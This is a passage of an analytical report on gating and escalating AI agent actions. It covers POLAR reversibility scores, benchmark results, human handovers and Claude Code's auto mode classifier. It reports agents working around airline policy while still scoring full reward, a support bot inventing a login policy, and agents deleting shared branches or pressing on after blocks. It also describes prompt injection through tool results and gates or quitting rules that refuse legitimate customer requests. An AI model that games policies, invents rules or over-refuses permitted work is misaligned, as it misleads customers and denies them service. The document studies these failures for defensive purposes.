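3. Restore seat 12A. This scores 1.00.

The lowest score is 0.855, so the gate releases all three changes. If the annotator had set the loss for the cancellation fee at 0.20, the first step would score 0.76 and the gate would veto the whole proposal, including the seat change. If check-in had already opened, the suitcase change would score 0 and the gate would also veto the proposal.

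Under the weakest-step rule, two easily undone steps can't offset an irreversible one, as they could in an average. But the rule doesn't add up losses. Ten hotel bookings that each score 0.855 also score 0.855 together, although the customer would pay ten fees to undo them. POLAR calculates a total loss only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

The score is also less precise than it looks. In one set of records, 979 approved sequences had only four different scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. These are effectively risk tiers, and a threshold of 0.82 would have vetoed the 105 sequences in the lowest tier. POLAR also computes the score without simulating the database after the change or testing whether the undo calls would work.

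### Gains on airline and losses on retail

Kang and colleagues tested six models in the three domains under four setups: no gate, a critic model adapted from a system called InferAct, a simpler registry of compensating actions, and POLAR. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and setup, with three attempts at each of 50 tasks. Each cell in the table gives the average reward without a gate, then with POLAR.

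| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

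POLAR improved the reward in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two that had done best without a gate got worse. In retail, GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell by 0.242, a loss of more than half of its successes.

These averages exclude runs that ended in technical errors, as more than half of Gemini's retail runs did. Kang and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using only the attempts that both arms had finished. Gemini's airline gain shrank to 0.067, with a confidence interval that included zero, and Llama's retail gain disappeared. The other three airline gains remained, as did the large retail losses of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B.

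### What an idle agent scores

The airline gains look less impressive beside the score of an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench were intentionally impossible, compared with 6% of the retail tasks, and that an agent passed them by leaving the database unchanged. On τ²-bench's version of the airline domain, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes an agent that learned in training to make no changes. It made none in 60 conversations and still succeeded in 31.7% of them.

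The four models that gained on airline started with rewards between 0.277 and 0.370, about what they could have scored by doing nothing. A gate that blocks many of their changes can easily help them, because many of those changes were wrong and refusing is often the right answer on airline, though seldom on retail. The two strongest models also have more to lose on airline, since they succeeded in 53% and 66% of runs without a gate.

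With POLAR, all four weaker models scored above 0.38, so idleness may not explain the whole gain. But another test by Kang and colleagues casts doubt on whether the search for undo sequences explains the rest. They ran Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks with a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same series of tests. The difference is too small to show that blocking nearly every change is better, but an operator could apparently have gotten these gains without writing any annotations.

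### Blocking the return a customer asked for

Suppose a customer's new shoes are the wrong size and she asks to return them. The store's policy allows it, and the agent calls the correct tool. POLAR's annotations classify the return of a delivered item as an external side effect, so the call scores 0 and the customer gets a refusal. The gate correctly treats the return as hard to reverse, but the customer has no wish to reverse it.

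This probably happened often. POLAR blocked 1,745 proposals across the six models. The most common entry in its log is GPT-OSS-120B trying to return delivered items, with 150 blocks, followed by the same model attempting exchanges, with 103. The annotation guide gives even a transfer to human staff a score of 0. Nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or legitimate, so the gate's false-positive and false-negative rates are unknown.

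Task reward can't replace those labels because it doesn't measure whether the gate prevented harm. If a customer wants order A canceled and the agent tries to cancel order B, the gate's veto saves order B. The reward is 0 with or without the veto, because order A remains active. When the gate blocks the shoe return, the reward drops from 1 to 0 even though the return would have caused no harm.

An agent can also earn full reward while breaking the rules. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which a customer asked to cancel two airline reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy didn't permit, then canceled both and received full credit. Without a guardrail, the agent committed 29 violations across the 50 airline tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses these tasks, records policy compliance separately and leaves it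 out of the score, much as the original benchmark does.

The expected answer in some tasks is open to dispute. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks in which an ambiguous policy allows more than one reasonable outcome. The benchmark's next version, τ³-bench, revised all seven, along with 22 others. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same clause, but the revision permits a workaround in one and forbids it in the other.

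A gate that checked authorization would probably have released the shoe return. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a gate called JevAct, which checks whether the policy allows a change and whether the customer asked for it. JevAct sends doubtful calls back to the agent to correct, with an explanation. On airline tasks, JevAct raised the share solved in all three attempts for four of six models and lowered it for two. The gains on telecom tasks were much larger, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising from 39.5% to 80.7%. But on telecom JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this check from that of the authorization check. The paper did not test JevAct on retail, where POLAR did the most damage.

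### Reverse plans and compensating transactions

The idea behind POLAR comes from classical planning, a branch of AI in which software works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A state is a list of facts, and an action changes some of them. An action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores every fact. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) gives special attention to a *reverse plan*, a single sequence that works from every relevant starting state. "Move the customer to 12A" is not a reverse plan for every move to seat 14C, because it works only for a customer who started in 12A. A support system therefore has to save the old seat before changing it.

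Deciding whether a reverse plan exists is NP-complete even if the plan has to be reasonably short, so no known method is fast in every case. POLAR avoids most of this difficulty because a person has already listed the possible undo calls, but any mistake in that list carries over to its verdict.

Real-world actions can also have more than one outcome. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add recovery costs to this theory. In their example, a shopping agent places an order and then needs to get the item back in its cart. Most steps cost 1, but a return costs 10. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and add it again, for a total cost of 3. If it has shipped, the cheapest route costs 12.

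Those are the costs when everything goes well. The item could sell out each time the agent tries to add it, forcing another search, so the worst-case cost has no limit. Canonaco and colleagues distinguish the lowest cost of a successful recovery from the highest cost of a guaranteed one. They suggest human approval for an action when the highest cost is unacceptable or unlimited. If an operator measures the steps in dollars, this figure can also help estimate *L* in the earlier rule for when review is worthwhile. A score of 0.855 doesn't help with that estimate, because it combines the size of a fee with the annotator's confidence.

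Database researchers had also worked on this problem. A long transaction can lock records that other people need, so *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a series of shorter ones, called a *saga*. Either every part succeeds or the database runs *compensating transactions* to make up for the parts that have finished. If a travel system has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

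Compensation doesn't fully restore the original state, because other people can see and respond to each booking as soon as it is complete. If another traveler found the flight full and took the train, canceling the booking frees the seat but doesn't bring that traveler back. A saga permits such side effects and compensates after something goes wrong, whereas POLAR requires a way to compensate before it allows the first step.

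### When the record returns but the flight has left

Suppose an agent cancels the wrong flight reservation on the morning of departure and an employee restores it that evening. The database is exactly as it was, but the customer has missed the flight. Similarly, deleting the sender's copy of an email doesn't remove the recipient's copy.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. It requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the person or organization the agent acts for can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The restored reservation can meet the first two conditions but fails the third, because the airport had already turned the customer away.

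Restoring a record can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added a later edit by somebody else, and then restored the saved original. This erased the later edit in all eight test cases. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the other person's work in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs. When the agent and the other person had changed the same line, the method stopped without changing the file. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. A benchmark that compared only the first and last states would count this as a perfect recovery.

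Operators sometimes restart an agent from a saved point after a crash, which restores the agent but not the record. If the agent issued a refund after that point, the customer still has the money, but the agent has no memory of sending it and may send it again. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a log of irreversible calls to prevent this. If the restarted agent repeats a logged call, the software returns the earlier result without running the call again.

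### Reversibility as the main risk feature

The best argument for putting reversibility first is that it protects against mistakes nobody recognizes in time to prevent them, as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does. Reversibility can also be easier to establish than *p*, the probability of harm. An operator can test an undo procedure right away on a copy of the database, while estimating *p* for rare failures takes thousands of cases.

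But an action with an undo procedure can still cause harm before anyone uses the procedure, such as the Saturday disruption for PocketOS's customers. An irreversible action is also not necessarily risky. For example, a support agent can't recall a booking confirmation, but a gate that stopped every confirmation would be useless.

There is also little evidence that classifying reversibility reduces interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi sorted tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and applied them to recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ²-bench and AgentDojo. In 1,209 harmless runs, a gate that required approval for any action that couldn't be exactly undone would have produced 1,891 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simpler gate that required approval for every change. Both would have stopped 18 of the 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action. A version that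 also treated reading a web page as a possible leak covered all 29, with 1,904 requests, but that improvement came from tracking where data might go.

The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a draft list of 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 of the 148 tools he rated. Many disagreements concerned what counts as an effect, such as whether a change that also sends a notification is still reversible. Two careful operators could therefore label the same tool differently without either making a factual mistake.

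Reversibility seems more useful for deciding how much evidence of authorization a gate should require than as a replacement for severity or authorization. Waghmare and Sufi don't propose it as a replacement, and POLAR's retail results are a good reason not to use it as one. For the shoe return, a clear request from the customer and a policy that allows returns should be enough for the gate to allow it, even though the gate can't find an undo sequence. If the agent tries to cancel a hotel room that the customer never mentioned, the gate should block the cancellation, even if rebooking the room would cost nothing.

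## When a support agent should hand over to a person

When POLAR vetoed the return of the shoes, the customer got a fixed refusal and nobody at the store looked at her request. A support agent can also hand a case like this to a person, but it can make a *missed escalation*, keeping a case that needed a person, or a *needless escalation*, passing on a case it would have handled correctly.

### Two answers that did harm without a tool call

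In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada would not pay. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

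Moffatt won the case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which means that a company failed to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and a customer lost money by relying on them. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the sum Rivers used, so the damages were probably C$10 too low.)

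Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it after travel. Speaking to a person didn't correct the chatbot's wrong answer, apparently because that question never came up.

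In April 2025 the company behind Cursor, the code editor later involved in the PocketOS deletion, had a similar problem. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users were logged out when they switched devices. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which did not exist. One email, which eWeek quotes from a deleted Reddit post, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Cofounder Michael Truell apologized and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Some users reported canceling their subscriptions, though Goldman doesn't give a number.

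Neither bot needed a tool call to do this harm, so a gate that inspects only tool calls would have missed both answers. A gate that compared each answer with the company's documents could have caught both, but the two cases needed different responses. At Air Canada, the gate would have found a page that contradicted the answer, and it could have shown the customer that page without involving a person. At Cursor, it would have found no such policy. The company had not yet diagnosed the fault, so no document contained the correct explanation, and a person had to take over. A support gate could reasonably escalate any reply that states a company rule without a source.

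### A disputed refund

Suppose a customer reports that a $600 phone never arrived, but the courier recorded it as delivered. The agent proposes a refund, and there is a 10% chance that this is a mistake. A handover costs $20, including the employee's time and the customer's wait, and the employee catches half of the agent's mistakes. The handover therefore prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × $600 = $30. This is more than the $20 cost, so the agent should hand over under the earlier rule *rpL* > *c*.

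If a refund is a mistake, handing the case to a person saves the store $300 on average and costs $20, so a missed handover costs the store $280. A needless handover costs $20. The store should therefore accept up to 14 needless handovers to avoid one missed one, which means handing over whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 15.

The table applies the same rule to a $60 phone case. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses $60 and may take $500 of future orders elsewhere.

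| | Refund the $600 phone | Refund the $60 case | Refuse to refund the $60 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a mistake** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Loss if mistaken** | $600 | $60 | $560 |
| **Average loss a handover prevents** | $30 | $3 | $28 |
| **Cost of a handover** | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| **Decision** | Escalate | Release | Escalate |

On these numbers, the agent may grant the small refund by itself but shouldn't refuse it by itself. The store would have to watch for customers who learn this and make false claims, because those claims would raise the chance that a refund is a mistake.

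The store can also express the rule as a confidence threshold below which the agent escalates, as Lonkar does for financial documents. An employee who catches half of the agent's mistakes is right 95% of the time, which puts the threshold for the phone at 91.7%. The agent is only 90% likely to be right, so it should escalate. If the employee were right 93% of the time, the threshold would be 89.7% and the agent should keep the case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the person who takes over never makes a mistake, which would raise the threshold to 96.7%.

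*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for the person's mistakes and adds the cost of the steps the agent would still need to finish alone. This raises the threshold early in a case, when most of that work is still ahead. The formula compares only escalating now with finishing alone, so it leaves out the option of checking once more before deciding.

The confidence threshold for handing over can be far lower in other work. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, assumes that a human review costs about 64% as much as an undetected error. Even with perfect reviewers, escalation would lower the expected cost only when the model was more likely to be wrong than right.

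### Why confidence is a poor trigger by itself

These formulas depend on the agent's true probability of being right, and a model's own confidence is often a bad estimate of it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then asked it to act on the prediction or escalate. They estimated that GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at a stated accuracy of 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Two support desks that gave these models the same instructions could therefore get very different numbers of handovers.

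Another test left out the stated accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high in individual conditions, which an operator who checked only the average would miss.

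DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to calculate the expected cost of each choice. When given an accuracy figure, the trained model made the right decision almost every time. Without one, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and was right only about 84% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to tell when it was likely to be wrong. A support agent seldom has a reliable accuracy figure for the case it is handling.

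Even perfect confidence estimates don't measure how large the loss from a mistake would be. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that a customer wants to close an account, and closing it by mistake would cost $5,000, so the expected loss is $100. The same agent is 50% sure which of two order numbers to look up, and a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. A rule that escalated every action below 90% confidence would let the agent close the account but send the lookup to a person.

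### Handing one step to a larger model

*Do I Need the Cloud?* tests a gate that considers both uncertainty and consequences. It escalates from a small model on the user's own machine to a larger one, not to a person. The small model proposes one tool call at a time, and the gate estimates the probability that the call is wrong. It uses several signals:

- the probabilities the model assigned to the text of the call
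- whether the call has the required fields in the right format
- whether repeated attempts produce the same call
- errors and repeated actions earlier in the session

If the estimate is low, the software runs the call. If the estimate is in the middle range, the small model gets one chance to check or revise the call. If it is high, the larger model takes over that step. The gate requires more certainty for calls in higher risk tiers. The last column of the table adds equivalents for a support agent.

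| Tier | Meaning | Office example | Support equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0** | Reads without changing anything | Search a calendar | Look up an order |
| **R1** | Small change that is easy to reverse | Save a draft email | Add a private note to a case |
| **R2** | Change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Email someone outside the company | Issue a refund |
| **R3** | Destructive or hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file | Permanently delete a customer's account |

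The tier applies to a call with its arguments, so calls to the same delete tool can fall in different tiers, depending on whether they delete a few messages or a whole mailbox. The scale covers only tool calls, so the Air Canada chatbot's reply would have had no tier. An operator could extend the scale by assigning R2 to any reply that promises money.

The main test used 100 scripted office tasks with about four steps each. The small model alone completed 48% of them and the larger model alone completed 82%. With the gate, the larger model took 30% of the steps and the success rate was 69%. Giving the larger model the same share of steps at random gave 60%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 18.8 points, so the gate may be no better than chance at picking steps. Choosing one model for the whole task at the start gave 57%, and the interval for the gate's advantage over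 this method runs from 2 to 22 points, which excludes zero. The experiment is therefore somewhat stronger evidence for choosing a model at each step than for using this gate to choose.

A smaller test of 52 single calls measured how well the signals separated wrong calls from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's uncertainty about its own text scored 0.565 alone, while all the signals together scored 0.829. This is further evidence against using the model's confidence as the only trigger for a handover.

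The experiment doesn't show that the risk tiers help. Without them, and with the same number of escalations, the success rate stayed at 82.7% and the number of wrong calls in R2 or above rose from two to three. That difference is too small to mean much, and the test contained no R3 calls. Success rates would also understate the value of tiers, since a wrong lookup and a wrong payment count as equal failures.

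A support desk could escalate some cases to a larger model and others to a person. A larger model may be better at working out how much of a partly used subscription to refund, but it has no more authority than the small one to make an exception to the policy, so that decision should go to a person.

### Letting the agent quit

An agent can also stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 scenarios in ToolEmu, the system in which a language model invents the tools' results. In these scenarios, the user's instructions leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

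Each model worked under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required it in certain situations, such as when the agent needed more information to act safely. A language model then scored the runs for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Allowing agents to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Requiring them to quit in those situations raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

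Quitting reduced some models' helpfulness by more than that average. GPT-4o's safety score rose from 0.89 to 1.87, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.16 to 0.85. On average, the six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The overall loss was closer to zero because most of the open-weight models seldom quit and their helpfulness scores rose slightly.

Claude 4 Sonnet had the largest safety gain, from 1.01 to 2.22, and quit 72% of the tasks. That may be reasonable when every scenario contains a trap, but a support desk couldn't operate with an agent that quit so often. The test included no ordinary tasks, so the rate of needless quitting is unknown. The scoring also favors quitting, because an agent that stops before making a risky call gets full marks for safety. GPT-5's result is more encouraging, because it quit only 12% of the tasks and its safety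 score still rose from 1.78 to 2.11.

Quitting also doesn't settle who should handle the case next. Only the user knows which Bitcoin address is right, so the agent should ask the user, and handing over to staff would waste time. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that a clarifying question would often be better than quitting. A support agent could ask the customer when the customer knows the missing fact. It could escalate when the company has to supply the fact or make the decision, as at Cursor, where asking the customer would not have revealed the bug.

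### Decisions about a person's rights

The law can require human involvement in some decisions even when a handover costs more than it saves. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A $60 refund probably doesn't meet that standard, but closing the account of a seller who makes a living on the platform might.

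According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a company may automate such a decision only if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorizes it. The company must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention. The agent can decide first, but the customer needs a working way to reach a person who can change the decision. Accuracy is not one of the three grounds, so an agent that is right 99.9% of the time still needs one of them.

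A person's name on the decision may not be enough either. The law firm Hogan Lovells interprets "solely" as meaning without meaningful and active human participation. An employee who approves every closure the agent proposes without reading the case is probably not participating in that sense. In the UK's version of the regulation, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

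### Late handovers and full queues

The best field data on handovers comes from Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an August 2024 experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, the company's shopping platform. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standardized requests, while the others handled every chat themselves. Monitoring software could hand chats to the supervisors, who could also step in on their own.

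People took over 65% of the agent's 11,069 chats. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from the start.

| | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software found a request beyond the agent's ability** | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| **Supervisor stepped in** | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
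| **Software detected frustration or doubt** | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| **No handover** | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

(The durations convert the paper's logarithmic coefficients into percentages. Wang and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, which gives 64.6% instead of 48% in the last row.)

Handovers prompted by customer frustration had the worst results. They tended to happen later in the chat, and the workers who took over sent about 9 messages instead of about 10 and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues conclude that people need to step in earlier. This is plausible, but Alibaba randomized which workers had the agent, not when they took over, so the experiment didn't test earlier handovers. The frustration group also contains only customers who were already upset, while the comparison chats include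 calm ones, so some of the gap would probably remain even with immediate handovers.

Customers who dealt only with the agent came back no more often than those who had dealt with a person, but they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's communication style. The agent may also have failed to hand over some chats that needed a person. Return rates and ratings can't identify those chats, especially since customers rated only about 17% of all chats in the experiment.

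A 65% handover rate was manageable partly because requests suitable for the agent made up less than 10% of all chats, and each of its chats already had a supervisor. A company that gave most of its chats to a similar agent could quickly overwhelm its staff. Current agents may need fewer handovers than one from 2024.

An agent that does well in tests can still hand over many chats needlessly. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which tests an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team, reports handoff precision and recall above 90%. Precision is the share of handovers that needed a person, and recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent handed over. Suppose both were exactly 90% in a test where half the cases needed a person. If only 2 in 100 live customers needed one and the agent's error rates stayed the same, it would hand over about 12 of every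 100 chats, about 10 of them needlessly.

A long queue also raises the cost of a handover. Suppose ten employees can each take six cases an hour, and the agent normally escalates 45 an hour. If a courier loses a truckload of parcels and escalations rise to 75, the queue grows by 15 an hour. After four hours, 60 customers are waiting and a new one will wait an hour. If the longer wait adds $15 to the cost of each handover, escalating the disputed $600 phone would cost $35 to prevent an average loss of $30, so it is no longer worthwhile. The gate could release such refunds until the queue clears and keep escalating larger ones. It should still escalate when a seller contests the closure of an account, however long the queue is.

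## Claude Code's auto mode as a classifier of tool calls

Coding agents can overload their reviewers too. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved nearly every request, and many probably did so without reading it. In auto mode, which Anthropic described on March 25, 2026, a language model reviews the agent's tool calls in the user's place. Anthropic has published auto mode's main rules and error rates, and several outside groups have tested it.

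### The path of one delete command

In one of the cases Anthropic designed auto mode to stop, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" deleted branches from a shared server. Auto mode first checks which tool the agent is calling. Calls to tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run immediately. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the developer can inspect those edits in version control. Shell commands, including the one to delete branches, go to the classifier, as do web requests and changes outside the project.

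Users can exempt commands, such as a code formatter, from the classifier. Auto mode suspends exemptions broad enough to cover almost any command, because otherwise the calls that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, has two stages. The first is a fast filter in which the model is told to block when in doubt and answers only "yes" (block the call) or "no" (allow it). The second, slower stage runs only after a "yes". The model gets the same prompt with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer decides whether the call is blocked. This stage is meant to allow harmless calls that the filter flagged.

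The delete command should fail both stages, because it destroys something and the user's request was vague. The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The agent could delete only the copies on the user's machine or ask what the user meant.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user. The coding agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested mostly kept going after a block, so a limit like this seems necessary. If no user was present, Claude Code originally ended the run at the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, it now keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue.

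### What the classifier doesn't receive

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, because an agent trying to finish its task may write a convincing but wrong justification for a dangerous step. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, because prompt injections enter through them. A separate program scans the results for injected instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

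The classifier can often judge a call without the missing text. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside Anthropic in which a user asked for read-only access to billing and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The mismatch was clear from the request and the call alone, and auto mode blocked the call.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, which made it worse on a test of overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

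The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never typed that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made up the name. It can also lack facts about an action's consequences. In the earlier hotel example, it would receive the edit that turns on encryption and the command that applies it, but not the Terraform plan that lists the deletion of the booking database. The current rules block applying a plan that destroys resources. To apply that rule here, the classifier would have to infer the deletion from the fact that RDS can't encrypt an existing database.

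Anthropic lets operators partly fill this gap by running a program that attaches a note to a tool's result. The classifier reads the note but not the result. For example, the program could count the deletions in a Terraform plan and report the number in the note.

When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the instructions the second agent receives look like a user's request, so everything they mention appears authorized. Auto mode therefore also reviews the delegation itself, while it can still compare the delegated task with what the user wrote.

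### The reasons for danger and the order of checks

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might act dangerously. The agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, follow a prompt injection, or be *misaligned*, pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice. It tuned the classifier on overeager actions and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples. The remedy is to block the action in every case, so the classifier doesn't have to identify the reason.

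The default configuration in March had more than twenty block rules in four groups. The last column gives the main feature that makes each example risky.

| Group | Example | Main risk feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Destroy or exfiltrate** | Mass deletion of cloud storage | Reversibility |
| **Degrade security** | Turning off logging | Harder to detect later harm |
| **Cross trust boundaries** | Running code copied from an outside repository | Trust boundary |
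| **Bypass review or affect others** | Changing a shared job the agent didn't create | Effects on third parties |

The classifier first checks whether a block rule matches the call. It then looks for an exception, such as one for installing software packages that the project already lists. Finally, it checks whether the user authorized the action. The classifier is supposed to judge the effect of a command and not just its text, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does.

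By default, the classifier trusted only the repository the agent was working in. A company could add its own domains, storage and services. Until it did, auto mode might block an upload to the company's cloud storage as a possible leak.

### Error rates and what they mean in use

Anthropic measured false positives on real tool calls by its employees, and false negatives on overeager actions from real sessions and on synthetic attempts to send data out.

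| | Real tool calls | Real overeager actions | Synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| **Error measured** | False positives | False negatives | False negatives |
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary work and also the least certain. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set while tuning the classifier, so the miss rate could be higher on new cases.

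The true share of dangerous calls is unknown, but if it were 20 in 10,000, a gate with these error rates would catch about 17 and miss 3. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless calls, or about 40. About 70% of its blocks would therefore be mistakes, even though more than 99% of its decisions would be correct.

With the fast filter alone, the gate would catch about 19 of the 20 dangerous calls but wrongly block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage means missing about two more dangerous calls but avoiding about 810 wrong blocks, so it is worthwhile unless a missed call does more harm than about 390 wrong blocks. A wrong block usually leads to only one retry. If a retry costs 10 cents, the break-even loss from a missed call is $39, so the filter alone seems the better choice for anything near a production database.

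With the filter alone, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 calls on average, and the user would have to approve prompts again. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 calls. An operator who wants the filter's lower miss rate for a few dangerous commands could instead require a person's approval for those.

False positives also make it hard to interpret how often auto mode intervenes. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". But if Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate applied at Gusto, a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Somebody would have to examine the blocked calls to find out how many were dangerous.

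### Recognizing danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous part of the action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history, or treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

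The classifier needs different evidence to judge whether a command is dangerous than to judge whether the user consented to it. A command to delete a database looks dangerous whoever asked for it, so a better list of dangerous commands helps the classifier recognize it. Such a list doesn't help with consent, which depends on how much the user meant to authorize with a few informal words.

The current rules require more specific consent for actions that a user can approve. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. A general "you can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new approval.

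Users can also withhold consent. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the reason for it has passed. Anthropic warns that the restriction can be lost if Claude Code removes that message when shortening a long conversation. Users who need a guarantee can instead put the restriction in a permission rule, which the software enforces separately.

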